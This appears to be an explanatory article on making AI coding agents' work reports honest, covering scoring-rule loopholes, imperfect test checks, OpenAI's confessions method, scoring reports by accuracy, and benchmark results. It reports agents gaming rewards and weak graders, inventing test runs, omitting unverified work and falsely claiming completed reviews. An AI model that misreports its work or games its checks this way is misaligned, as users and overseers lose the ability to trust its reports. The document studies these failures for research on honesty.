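The term (p − c)² is zero only when p, the stated chance that the code works, equals c, the true chance, so the model does best by stating the true chance. But c × (1 − c) is zero when c is 0 as well as when c is 1. A model trained only on this penalty could therefore get a perfect score by writing broken code and stating that it has a 0% chance of working.

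Adding one point for working code removes that loophole. With an honest estimate, the average score becomes c − c × (1 − c), or c², which rises as the code improves. For code with a 70 per cent chance of working, an honest estimate scores 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

The estimates can only be as accurate as the check used to train them. If 70 per cent of patches work and the tests pass all of those plus 40 per cent of the faulty ones, 82 per cent of patches pass, and the model learns to estimate 82 per cent instead of 70. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes one way to improve the check, by having an AI judge remove training tasks that have unclear instructions or tests that don't match the instructions. This improved the reward for code, but not for reports about it. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks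 and made little difference on a third.

Users also can't tell from a calibrated probability what the agent ran. An agent could correctly give its patch a 70 per cent chance of working and still report a test run that never happened.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for admitting what it did. After the model answers, the developer asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut.

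In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote these word counts after its sentences, but the first sentence was not 12 words long. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all answers, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour.

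OpenAI also tested the method with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, and its true accuracy fell. An equally weak grader scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The result is encouraging because the graders that score work reports are also easy to fool. However, OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained on a small scale.

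Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A user who sees only the main answer would still read the false claim, so a coding product would have to show the confession or use it to correct the report. In most of the failed confessions, the model had misunderstood the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore help more when the model never ran a test, which is visible in the transcript, than when it hasn't recognised a fault.

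### Rewarding accurate work reports

Yang and colleagues propose giving an agent one score for the task and another for its report. To test a scoring method, they suggest scoring the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much. The task score should be the same for all three.

They include the hedged report because a penalty for false claims alone would favour saying nothing. In one session, an agent reported adding an explanatory label to seven places on a website, but one of these, a button on a chart, didn't have the label. Suppose the other six did, and that an invented scoring scheme deducts three points for a false claim. In the last column, each supported claim also earns one point.

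| Report | Penalty only | Penalty and credit |
|---|---|---|
| "All seven places have the label." | −3 | 3 |
| "Six places have it. The chart button does not." | 0 | 7 |
| "I made some changes. Please check them." | 0 | 0 |

With only the penalty, the vague report scores as well as the accurate one. Giving credit makes the accurate report score higher, but it could also teach an agent to pad its reports with trivial true statements. A real scheme would therefore have to give more weight to the claims a user relies on.

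Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained against a detector may learn to evade it. They haven't tried this training, and say its effect on honesty and on progress with the task is unknown. In the most similar experiments, by Bottman and Oblomkov, rewarding small models too heavily for proven faults led them to call working code buggy. A coding agent could similarly learn to list so many untested conditions that the user stops reading them.

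### Published rules and measured behaviour

OpenAI says it wants its models to follow its published policies and "truthfully report on their actions". According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's prompting documentation asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results. But on OverclaimBench, about two thirds of all runs by OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ended in a misleading report.

These long reviews show that models can fail often under some conditions despite a stated aim, but they don't show how often the models mislead users in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5 also falsely claimed many times to have completed a full review, although Anthropic counts such claims as a fault in its own assessments.

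A rule about commands and results would not have prevented some of these reports. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully said that it had compiled every module, but it left out that it had never opened some of them. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report also name the version and conditions the agent checked, and state what the agent has not verified.
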